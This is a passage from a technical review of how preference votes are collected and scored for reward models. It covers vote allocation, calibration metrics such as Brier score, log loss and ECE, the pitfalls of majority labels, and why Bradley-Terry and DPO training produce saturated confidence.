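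Experiments mostly favor spreading labels over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to predict how a panel would vote. The first additional vote on an item improved the predictions 2.5 to 3 times as much as the second did. Spreading votes over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14.

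The evidence for training a preference model is weaker. Li and colleagues compared two ways of allocating 50,000 votes, with one vote on each of 50,000 pairs or ten votes on each of 5,000. With Gemma-2-9B, single votes did better, giving a mean squared distance of 0.076 from the vote shares, against 0.097 for ten votes per pair. They attribute the gap to the greater variety of prompts. But they also used reinforcement learning for the single votes and ordinary supervised training for the vote shares, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the data.

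Many votes per pair are better when the evaluator wants to measure how raters split. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgments. Extra items helped more than extra ratings for a measure that counts wins, but extra ratings helped more for average absolute error and for a measure of distance between distributions. Even with 1,000 items, a reliable comparison on absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item.

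A sensible plan is to collect single votes for most of the training data and repeated votes for a smaller test set. Two votes per pair are enough to estimate the average amount of disagreement. Ten or more are better for finding the contested pairs or comparing groups, though even ten leave a wide margin of error on any one pair.

### When a question has a correct answer

Some critics object that a vote share is the wrong target for a question of fact. Even if 70% of annotators prefer the answer that gives Sydney as Australia's capital, the probability that Sydney is the capital is zero. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) makes this argument about language models in general, using a survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give that idea a 10% chance. Wagner and Abend criticise earlier work that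 defined a model as calibrated if its probabilities matched the proportions of annotators' answers.

A vote share can also understate how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose ten people judge a factual question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a seven-to-three vote makes the majority's answer about 97% likely to be correct, because the four extra votes multiply the odds by 7/3 four times. When people share a misconception, their mistakes aren't independent and the calculation fails. The same 70/30 split could therefore belong to an answer that is almost certainly right or to one that is wrong.

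I think the objection is correct about truth but doesn't count against vote shares as a target for predicting preferences. When a preference model outputs 70%, it predicts the share of people who prefer that response, so it is accurate if 70% of them do, even if they are mistaken. Wagner and Abend's own solution is similar, since they would have a model state that most people believe the Earth is round and some believe it is flat, which reports the disagreement without endorsing both sides.

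Using the number for another purpose can cause harm. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot on the Sydney votes will teach it to give a popular wrong answer. Before collecting votes, it therefore helps to sort pairs by whether two people who knew all the relevant facts could still reasonably disagree about which response is better.

If informed annotators couldn't reasonably disagree about which response is better, the pair is factual. Its label should come from running the code, checking the calculation or looking up the source, and the votes are useful only as a record of what people believe. If informed annotators could reasonably disagree, the pair is evaluative and the vote share is the right target. The choice between a gold and a silver necklace is evaluative, and so is the choice between two correct proofs when one is shorter and the other easier to follow.

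In many pairs, each answer is better in a different way, such as when one is well written but has a wrong date and the other is dull but has no wrong dates. For these pairs, annotators should see the fact-check result before they vote, so that any disagreement is about how much the error matters, not whether it exists. Asking about each quality separately also helps. MultiPref's annotators judged truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness individually and also gave an overall preference.

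A different approach is to infer the true preference from the votes. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every pair has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. Their method alternates between estimating these preferences from the votes, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and re-estimating each annotator's reliability from how often they match the estimates. Pairs on which reliable annotators disagree get less weight in training.

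Weighting annotators' votes by their estimated reliability can work well on factual pairs, provided that the dataset records who cast each vote and most mistakes are independent. On evaluative pairs, an annotator who consistently likes short answers in a group that likes long ones will get a low reliability score for having different taste. Huang and colleagues say the hidden preference isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the method still gives that annotator's votes less influence.

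### Votes from language models

Repeated human votes are expensive, so developers may have a language model simulate many different people instead. Li and colleagues did this for both training and their main test. They also tested their judges on PandaLM, a dataset with three human votes per pair, but scored them only against the majority vote. That score can't show whether the judges' probabilities matched the split in human votes.

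Labels from language models probably contain too little disagreement. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts, while language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. *TaP* presents this as a sign of reliability, but someone using the models' labels to measure how divided people are would miss about half of the disagreement.

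Language models may also agree with some people more than others. Jha tested three as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Some of their disagreement was unrelated to taste, since they reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places, and changing the required output format led one judge to give a different answer on more than half of a sample of 500.

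More simulated votes don't solve this. With a thousand of them, the sampling formula will show almost no noise in the estimate of how often the simulator chooses A, even if that estimate is 20 points away from the human share. Simulated votes are fine for testing software or for experiments where the researcher needs to know the true split in advance. Before using them to judge a preference model, an evaluator should collect repeated human votes on a few hundred of the same pairs, chosen at random, and check that the simulated shares match, especially on the pairs where people are most divided.

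## Scoring predicted probabilities against the votes

An evaluator can compare a model's probabilities with people's recorded votes. For a reward model, the evaluator must first convert margins to probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula. A language-model judge may instead write its probability as text, which sometimes contains no usable number. Li and colleagues run the text through a parser that returns either a probability or a failure. The evaluator should decide beforehand how to count failures, because dropping them removes the pairs that caused them from the evaluation.

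### Squared error and the Brier score

If q is the model's probability for the first response in a pair and p-hat is that response's observed vote share, the squared error used earlier is

squared error = average of (q − p-hat)²

A model that is 20 percentage points off on every pair scores 0.04. With only a few votes per pair, the score also contains sampling noise, which the evaluator can estimate and subtract.

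The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, uses a single vote instead of a share. The vote y is 1 if the voter chose the first response and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (q − y)²

On a pair where a fraction p of people prefer the first response, using a single vote adds p(1 − p) to the expected squared error, as noted earlier. This follows from averaging over the two possible votes:

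p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The two sides are equal because both multiply out to q² − 2pq + p. Averaging over a test set gives

expected Brier score = squared error against the true shares + average of p(1 − p)

The second term is the lowest possible expected Brier score on those pairs. In the four-pair example, where 95%, 80%, 60% and 55% of people prefer the more popular response, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.2475, for an average of 0.174.

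### Log loss

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the voter picked:

log loss = average of −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

If the model gave the voter's choice a probability of 50%, the loss for that vote is 0.69. At 10% the loss is 2.3, and at 1% it is 4.6. Most reward models are trained to minimise this same loss, which is called cross-entropy in that setting. An evaluator with several votes per pair can replace y with p-hat, which gives exactly the average loss over the individual votes.

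Here are the expected scores for the four-pair example, including a fourth model that always predicts 0.5. Accuracy is measured against the majority's choices, and the other columns are measured against people's votes.

| Model | Accuracy | Squared error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.99 | 100% | 0.096 | 0.270 | 1.274 |
| B: the true share | 100% | 0 | 0.174 | 0.515 |
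| C: always 0.51 | 100% | 0.072 | 0.246 | 0.684 |
| Coin flip: always 0.5 | 50% | 0.076 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Model A has perfect accuracy but scores worse than the coin flip on all three probability measures. It does well on pair 1, with a Brier score of 0.049, but scores 0.392 on pair 3 and 0.441 on pair 4. A model that is certain of the majority's choice has a Brier score of 1 − p, where p is the share of people who made that choice, so it beats the coin flip only when more than three quarters of people agree. For log loss, a prediction of 0.99 needs about 85% agreement to beat the coin flip.

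Brier scores lie close together, which can make large differences look small. Here a perfect model would score 0.076 better than a coin flip. Model C is better than a coin flip by 6% of that amount, and Model A is worse than a coin flip by 26% of it.

The two scores differ most on extreme predictions. If Model A predicted 0.999 instead of 0.99, its Brier score would rise only from 0.270 to 0.274, but its log loss would rise from 1.274 to 1.900. A model that predicts exactly 1 has an infinite log loss if even one person disagrees. Li and colleagues therefore keep predictions slightly away from 0 and 1 by clipping them when they train judges with a logarithmic reward.

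When log loss is clipped, a very confident model's score depends partly on the limit the evaluator chooses. An always-majority model that predicts exactly 1 would score 1.274 with a limit of 0.99 and 3.8 with a limit of 0.999999, so the limit should be reported with the score. The Brier score is better as the main reported measure because no single vote can add more than 1 to the total, while log loss is useful for finding predictions that are far too certain.

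### Hard and soft labels

Halpern and colleagues arrange the common measures in a grid, according to whether the labels and the predictions are hard or soft. Hard ones give only a winner, while soft ones give a vote share or a probability.

| | Hard prediction | Soft prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard label** | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (log loss) |
| **Soft label** | Regret | Brier score |

Regret is the share of annotators who disagree with the model's choice, minus the share who would disagree with the best choice. Picking the less popular response gives a regret of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on pair 1 of the example, but only 0.10 on pair 4. This makes regret a better measure than accuracy of how much a wrong pick matters. It still can't distinguish Models A, B and C, which all pick the majority's choice and have zero regret, because it uses the vote shares but ignores the models' probabilities.

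Halpern and colleagues use "Brier score" for the squared error against vote shares, while many other papers use it for the squared error against single outcomes. Model B would score 0 by the first definition and 0.174 by the second, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

The grid also uses "hard label" for both a single person's vote and a panel's majority label. The two look identical in a data file, but scoring probabilities against majority labels picks the wrong model as the best predictor of the split. Against majority labels, Model A's Brier score is 0.0001 and Model B's is 0.101. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a model that reports the true probability of the label, and when the label is the whole population's majority choice, that probability is always 0 or 1.

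### Calibration and the reliability diagram

The Brier score combines everything into one number, so it doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. A calibration check does. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of votes that went that way. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by how many predictions it holds:

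ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

All of Model A's predictions for the popular response fall into the top bin, where the average prediction is 0.99. That response received only 72.5% of the votes, so Model A's ECE is 0.265. Model C predicts 0.51 for the same response, which gives it an ECE of 0.215, and Model B's ECE is zero.

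A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. According to *RewardUQ*, when the diagram covers the full range from 0 to 1, overconfidence gives a line flatter than the diagonal and underconfidence gives an S-shaped curve. The overconfident line is flatter because predictions near 0 and 1 go with observed frequencies closer to one half.

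ECE depends on the choice of bins, and it is rarely zero on real data even for a perfect model. If a bin holds 100 independent votes on evenly divided pairs, the observed frequency will typically differ from 50% by about four points by chance. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model predicts 70% on two pairs whose true shares are 95% and 45%. The average share is 70%, so the bin shows no error, though the model is 25 points wrong on both. Errors for different groups of voters can cancel in the same way.

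### Majority labels reverse the result

Suppose an evaluator computes ECE for the four-pair example but uses the majority's choice as the label. The popular response then wins every time, so the observed frequency is 100%. Model A predicted 0.99, so its ECE is 0.01. Model B's predictions average 0.725, so its ECE is 0.275. Model A appears almost perfectly calibrated and Model B badly calibrated, even though Model B gets every vote share right and Model A's predictions don't account for disagreement.

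Baan, Aziz and colleagues describe this problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They require that a model count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly how people's judgments divide. They then consider an oracle that reports the observed vote shares. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree. ECE counts the difference as error, so the oracle could improve its score only by misreporting the votes.

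Their test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its creators picked sentences on which no more than three of five earlier annotators agreed. Baan and colleagues compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a small language model, before and after temperature scaling. They measured ECE against the majority label and the average distance between each prediction and the human votes.

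| | Accuracy | ECE against majority labels | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle had the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by about four fifths but its distance from the votes by only about a sixth. Scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

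To see how good a model could realistically be, Baan and colleagues built two stand-ins for an excellent classifier by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item. The two had almost the same pattern of errors, with a divergence of 0.004. RoBERTa's divergence from that pattern was 0.688 before scaling and still 0.611 afterward, although the scaled model's ECE of 0.03 had made it seem to need little further improvement.

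They proposed three replacements that compare predictions with votes item by item, so they need no bins:

- The entropy error compares how undecided the model is with how undecided people are.
- The ranking score is the fraction of items on which the model puts the options in the same order as the votes do.
- The distribution error is the distance between the predicted and observed shares, which is the last column of the table.

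Only the distribution error is very useful for preference pairs. With two options, the ranking score is just accuracy against the majority. The entropy error is the same whether a model predicts 70% for the first response or 70% for the second.

The distribution error for a pair is |q − p-hat|, and it is reliable only when the pair has many votes. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, but it isn't one when votes are scarce. With one vote per pair, the expected absolute error in the four-pair example is 0.280 for Model A and 0.348 for Model B, so the overconfident Model A again scores better. Squaring the difference avoids this problem. The problem hardly matters with 100 votes per item, as in ChaosNLI.

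ECE against majority labels shows whether a model's number works as the probability that the majority will prefer a response. This may be useful to a developer who only wants to know which response will win, but it is a mistake to treat the same number as a forecast of the vote share. An election forecaster, for example, might be 99% sure that a candidate will win but expect them to get 55% of the vote.

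### Data stored as chosen and rejected

If a script puts the chosen response first in every pair, the first response always wins, which makes a calibration check meaningless even if each label is one person's honest vote.

Suppose ten people vote on pair 3, where 60% of people prefer the popular response, and the file stores each vote as a separate row. Six rows list the popular response as chosen and four list the other response. Model B correctly gives the popular response a probability of 0.6, so it gives the chosen response 0.6 in six rows and 0.4 in the other four.

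| Prediction for the first response | Wins when the chosen response is always first | Wins when each row counts in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 |

In the stored order, both bins show a frequency of 100%, and a perfect model gets an ECE of 0.48. The frequencies become correct and the ECE falls to zero if each row is counted a second time with the responses swapped, the label reversed and the prediction changed from q to 1 − q.

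When every label is 1, the ECE is the average probability that the model gave to the rejected response, so the best way to lower it is to be more certain. If one vote on each of the example's four pairs is stored this way, Model A's expected ECE is 0.280 and Model B's is 0.348.

*RewardUQ* scores every pair in both orders for this reason, which doubles the size of the test set and makes the reliability diagram symmetrical about its centre. For a reward model, swapping the responses only changes the sign of the margin. A preference model that reads both responses together may judge them differently when their order changes, so the evaluator has to run it again on the swapped pair.

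The storage convention still affects published diagrams. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which covers reward learning for control tasks, the preferred item always comes second and the label is always 1. The paper gives this as the reason its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Half the range is enough if the diagram compares the model's probability for the item it scores higher with how often people chose that item, because the other half would be a mirror image. Readers should check that the diagram plots this comparison.

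The Brier score and log loss don't have this problem. Reversing both the prediction and the label leaves the error on each vote unchanged, so a reward model gets the same score whichever response is listed first.

### A coin flip has perfect calibration

Scoring each pair in both orders fixes the labels but gives the coin-flip model a perfect calibration score. Each pair appears once in each order, so the first response wins exactly half the time across the test set. A model that always predicts 0.5 therefore has an ECE of zero, even though its predictions carry no information about which response people prefer.

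The Brier score separates the two qualities that matter here. If every distinct prediction has its own bin and each pair appears in both orders, then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + 0.25

The calibration error is like ECE but squares the gaps. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's observed frequency and 50%, so it is high when the model's predictions separate pairs that people vote on differently. The table adds a model that always gives the more popular response a probability of 72.5%, the average share in the example.

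| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.99 for the popular response | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| B: the true share | 0 | 0.076 | 0.174 |
| C: always 0.51 for the popular response | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.246 |
| Always 0.725 for the popular response | 0 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.) Three of these models have perfect calibration, but their Brier scores run from 0.174 to 0.250. Model A has the same resolution as the model that always predicts 0.725, because both identify the preferred response in every pair but provide no other information. Model A's Brier score is worse only because its confidence is miscalibrated.

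*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) extends this decomposition to test sets with full vote distributions and more than two options. It uses resolution to explain why models trained on vote shares outperform models trained with label smoothing, a method that adds the same small amount of doubt to every label. The models' uncertainty had a correlation of 0.64 with people's uncertainty when trained on vote shares, and at most 0.49 when trained with label smoothing.

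A model with the same uncertainty on every item can still have a resolution well above zero. The paper says its resolution will be near zero, which is true of a coin flip but too strong as a general rule. The model that always predicts 0.725 has a resolution of 0.051, which comes from picking the right side. Only the remaining 0.026 of Model B's resolution comes from identifying which pairs are close.

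An evaluator can check for that ability directly by grouping pairs by the model's confidence in its favourite and seeing whether the favourite's share of the votes rises with confidence. For Model B it rises from 55% to 95%. For Models A and C, all four pairs fall into a single group. A reliability diagram should also show how many predictions each bin holds. *RewardUQ* does this by shading the bars, so a reader can see whether nearly all of a model's predictions are near the middle.

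### How reward models score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, included an early check on large preference models. It plotted accuracy against the difference between the two responses' scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, accuracy should be 73% at a difference of 1 and 88% at a difference of 2. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the predicted curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied.

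The labels in this check were individual votes that crowdworkers cast during their own conversations with a chatbot, so the result is evidence that the predicted probabilities matched how often such people chose each response, at least on average. This evidence applies to responses like those in the training data. The paper reports that calibration got worse at higher scores and that the preference model was confidently wrong on a few test pairs. In those pairs, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was well written but subtly false. Researchers had written the worst example by hand, whereas the preference model had trained only on text from language models.

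More recent studies mostly use benchmarks with a definite right answer. They measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is different from how well it predicts the split in people's votes. If 20% of people will miss a bug, a model that predicts votes correctly should give the working code 80%, which would look underconfident on such a benchmark.

*RewardUQ* tested four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to reward models, using the chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench as labels. It reports an ECE below 0.1 for the two Qwen3 model sizes it examined most closely, 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions were bunched near 0.5, and their confident predictions were slightly overconfident. *RewardUQ* suggests that larger models' overconfidence may explain why its combined score for accuracy and confidence improved less and less with size.

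Two things make the ECE figure less impressive. The researchers chose training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on a separate validation set, so these are not typical reward models. Also, a low ECE for predictions near 0.5 means that the model was right only slightly more than half the time on those pairs, which is well calibrated but not very useful on a benchmark where every pair has a clear answer.

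Other recent figures are harder to compare. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains models to give each response a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. On RewardBench, ECE fell from 26.7% for the untuned Qwen2.5-32B to 10.6% with the new method and 5.2% with extra training on quality labels. The study computed ECE after grouping the ratings into bad, normal and good, using labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The figures therefore measure calibration on the quality of single responses, not on the share of people who prefer one response to another.

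*WildReward* (2026) tests its models on chosen and rejected responses from RM-Bench. It uses half the data to fit a formula that converts margins into confidence, and measures ECE on the other half. This is a fair test of the converted numbers, but a developer who uses the raw margins shouldn't expect the same calibration.

The broadest comparison, by Thies and colleagues in May 2026, covers the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each test item has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted the four rewards into probabilities of being the best response, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. They then sorted all the responses into ten bins by probability and compared the probabilities in each bin with how often its responses were correct. They left out the "Ties" section and two models whose training didn't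 produce Bradley-Terry rewards.

The link between accuracy and calibration was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics because a small slip can make a whole answer wrong. The formula printed in the appendix divides each raw reward by the sum of the four and omits the exponential that Bradley-Terry rewards require, so anyone repeating the study should check its code.

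Some of the link between accuracy and ECE comes from the test format. Suppose a reward model always gives one response a probability of 1 and the other three 0, and is right on 85% of prompts. The responses it gives 1 are correct 85% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The responses it gives 0 are correct 5% of the time, a gap of 0.05, and they make up three quarters of all predictions. The ECE is therefore 0.075, which looks respectable for a model that is always fully confident. At 60% accuracy, the same kind of model would have an ECE of 0.20. Among models that give only 0s and 1s in this way, accuracy and ECE would be perfectly correlated, yet a model that gave every response 25% would score better than all of them, with an ECE of zero.

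## How training produces saturated confidence

Most reward models learn by minimising log loss on their training pairs. When the labels are majority choices, this loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of the labelled response approaches 1, no matter how many annotators disagreed. This training therefore produces saturated confidence, meaning predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1 whatever the vote share.

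### The loss on one pair

Take the pair on which six of ten annotators preferred response A. If the file holds only the majority label "A preferred", the loss on this pair is

loss = −ln q

where q is the predicted probability of A, which the Bradley-Terry formula computes from the margin. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is q − 1. This is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, and the best margin is infinite.

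With the soft label 0.6, the loss is

loss = −[0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)]

Its slope is q − 0.6, which reaches zero when the model predicts 60%. In general, the best margin for a vote share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.405 for this pair.

| Margin | Predicted probability of A | Slope with majority label | Slope with soft label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.405 | 60% | −0.40 | 0 |
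| 2 | 88% | −0.12 | +0.28 |
| 4.6 | 99% | −0.01 | +0.39 |

Training raises the margin where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive. No model reaches an infinite margin, because the slope flattens as the margin grows. In the simplest case, where training adjusts the margin directly in small steps, getting from 50% to 99% takes about ten times as much training as getting from 50% to 90%, and getting from 50% to 99.9% takes about ten times as much as getting to 99%. So the model's confidence on this pair depends on when the developer stops training, not on how many people voted for B.

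The same thing happens across a whole dataset. Once a model favours the labelled response in every training pair, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss on every pair and leaves the accuracy at 100%. Developers can't see the problem in the training curves either. The lowest possible loss on the 60/40 pair is 0 with the majority label and 0.673 with the soft label, so a developer who compares the two curves may conclude that majority labels work better.

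### One vote per pair

Individual votes don't have this problem on average. If the ten votes appear as ten separate rows, the average slope is 0.6(q − 1) + 0.4q = q − 0.6, the same as for the soft label. A single vote from a randomly chosen person has the same expected slope.

Training on single votes can prevent overconfidence only if the model averages over many of them. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a long answer and a short one, and for each pair 60% of people prefer the long answer. Each pair gets one vote. A model that can tell the answers apart only by length has to give all 100 pairs the same margin, so it learns to predict about a 60% chance that the long answer wins. If the labels were instead the majority choices of large panels, nearly all of them would favour the long answer, and the same model would become almost certain.

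A large language model can recognise each of the 100 pairs by its wording and fit a separate margin to each. Each pair has only one vote, so the margin that minimises its loss is infinite. About 60 of these margins favour the long answer and 40 favour the short one. The training loss approaches zero. On a new pair, the model may be very confident in either answer, depending on which training examples the pair resembles.

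Training on single votes doesn't always lead to memorisation. Anthropic's 2022 models learned from single votes, and on helpfulness data their probabilities closely matched how often people chose each response. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for calibrators, which are small corrections that a developer fits to a finished classifier's probabilities. Calibrators fitted to majority labels stayed systematically wrong about how annotators divided, but fitting to one randomly chosen annotation per example gave an expected calibration error within 0.6 percentage points of fitting to all the annotations. A calibrator usually has very few parameters, though, so it can't memorise examples the way a large reward model can.

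Soft labels from small panels can also saturate a model, because small panels are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three voters will all agree 52% of the time and five voters 33% of the time. A unanimous panel produces a soft label of 0 or 1, and the margin that best fits such a label is infinite, as it is for a majority label.

### The same effect without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a response-writing model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same log loss, but computes the margin from how much training has changed the model's probabilities of writing the two responses:

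margin = β × [ln(π(A) / π(B)) − ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))]

Here π(A) is the model's probability of writing A, and π_ref(A) is the corresponding probability for a copy frozen before training. The developer sets β, and a higher value is meant to keep the model closer to that copy.

If every label favours response A over response B, the optimal margin between them is infinite, and the model can reach it only by never writing B. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that this holds for any value of β, and that a true preference rate of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample.

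Suppose the frozen copy writes A and B equally often. DPO on the true vote share, 80% for A, gives a model that writes A 80% of the time with β at 1 and about 53% of the time with β at 10. With only a single vote, for A, the best solution at both settings is to write A every time. In a small simulation with three possible responses and one vote on each pair, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO always chose the response that had won both its comparisons, whatever the value of β.

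*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) argues that real preference datasets come close to this situation, because they have one or a few annotations per pair while the models have billions of parameters. A higher β slows convergence to the extreme solution but doesn't prevent it. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes the same argument about pairs on which all annotators agree.

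Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the infinite target with a finite one. In the two-response example, a model trained on a unanimous preference for A writes A 62% of the time with β at 1 and 51% with β at 10. The finite target limits the model's confidence, but it can't recover discarded votes. If a 60/40 pair and a unanimous pair both carry the label "A preferred", they have the same target under IPO.

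They also explain why ordinary reward models suffer less than the theory predicts. Developers regularise reward models, so the models never reach the infinite rewards that would fit the labels best. This underfitting protects the response-writing model in the next stage of training. DPO skips the reward model and so loses that protection.

### Do reward models notice divided pairs?

Real reward models don't reach infinite margins, so only a test can show how they behave on pairs that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

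To learn why annotators disagreed, the researchers first read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
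| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity, or how much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both responses refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
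| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 for each dataset, so the percentages are rough. Refusals matter more in MultiPref, which includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model. They trained one version on majority labels and another on each annotator's vote as a separate example, and tested both on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large public reward models, but only on MultiPref, because both had already been trained on HelpSteer2.

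On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its higher-scored response an average probability of 79%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was 66%. Training on every vote lowered these averages to 67% and 58%. The models could therefore to some extent recognise when two responses were equally good, but Zhang and colleagues report that they were similarly confident whether annotators were divided or agreed.

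They also trained models to predict the 1-to-5 scores that HelpSteer2's annotators gave each response. In the version trained on aggregated scores, the average gap between the two predicted scores fell from 1.57 on agreed pairs to 1.22 on divided pairs. But it was 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, where an evaluator would hope for a smaller gap.

A second test measured whether small margins identify divided pairs, meaning those with strong, opposing preferences. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen comparison pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

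| Reward model | Test data | Accuracy on individual votes | AUROC for divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | MultiPref | 65.1% | 0.494 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | MultiPref | 63.8% | 0.400 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | MultiPref | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
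| Bradley-Terry, every vote | HelpSteer2 | 67.8% | 0.489 |

None of the six models did better than guessing, although all picked the preferred response well over half the time. Models that predict a spread of rewards for each response did better, reaching 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2.

The test is harsh on ordinary reward models in two ways. A correct Bradley-Terry model gives a margin near zero both to pairs that split people evenly and to pairs that everyone calls a tie, so it would have trouble telling them apart if the comparison group includes ties. The panels were also small, so some "agreed" pairs are really divided. These problems make the exact scores hard to interpret, but they don't explain why the spread-based models did so much better on the same pairs.

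It is more surprising that training on every vote didn't help, since according to the loss argument it should have. Models trained this way became less confident, but by about the same amount on agreed and divided pairs. Individual votes can correct a model's average confidence fairly easily. But to predict which pairs will divide people, the model also has to learn what those pairs look like, which is harder with only a few votes on each.

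Language-model judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues asked one to compare the responses in each MultiPref pair and allowed it to call a tie. It named a winner on 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and on 73.8% of the pairs where they were divided. The judge was prompted rather than trained on these votes, so the reward-model loss can't be the only cause of misplaced confidence.

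### Soft labels against majority labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares Bradley-Terry models trained on soft labels with ones trained on majority labels. It uses Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and tests them on RewardBench and the human-preference part of PPE. Each cell in the table lists the soft-label result first and the majority-label result second. Lower Brier scores are better.

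| Training data | Parameters | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE accuracy | PPE Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% → 58.6% | 0.264 → 0.310 | 55.6% → 56.2% | 0.248 → 0.288 |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% → 75.9% | 0.209 → 0.194 | 59.3% → 57.1% | 0.236 → 0.295 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% → 69.0% | 0.203 → 0.244 | 60.4% → 59.9% | 0.234 → 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% → 73.5% | 0.204 → 0.198 | 57.3% → 57.4% | 0.241 → 0.241 |
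| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% → 85.1% | 0.130 → 0.141 | 60.4% → 60.0% | 0.248 → 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% → 64.8% | 0.222 → 0.252 | 59.0% → 59.0% | 0.276 → 0.291 |
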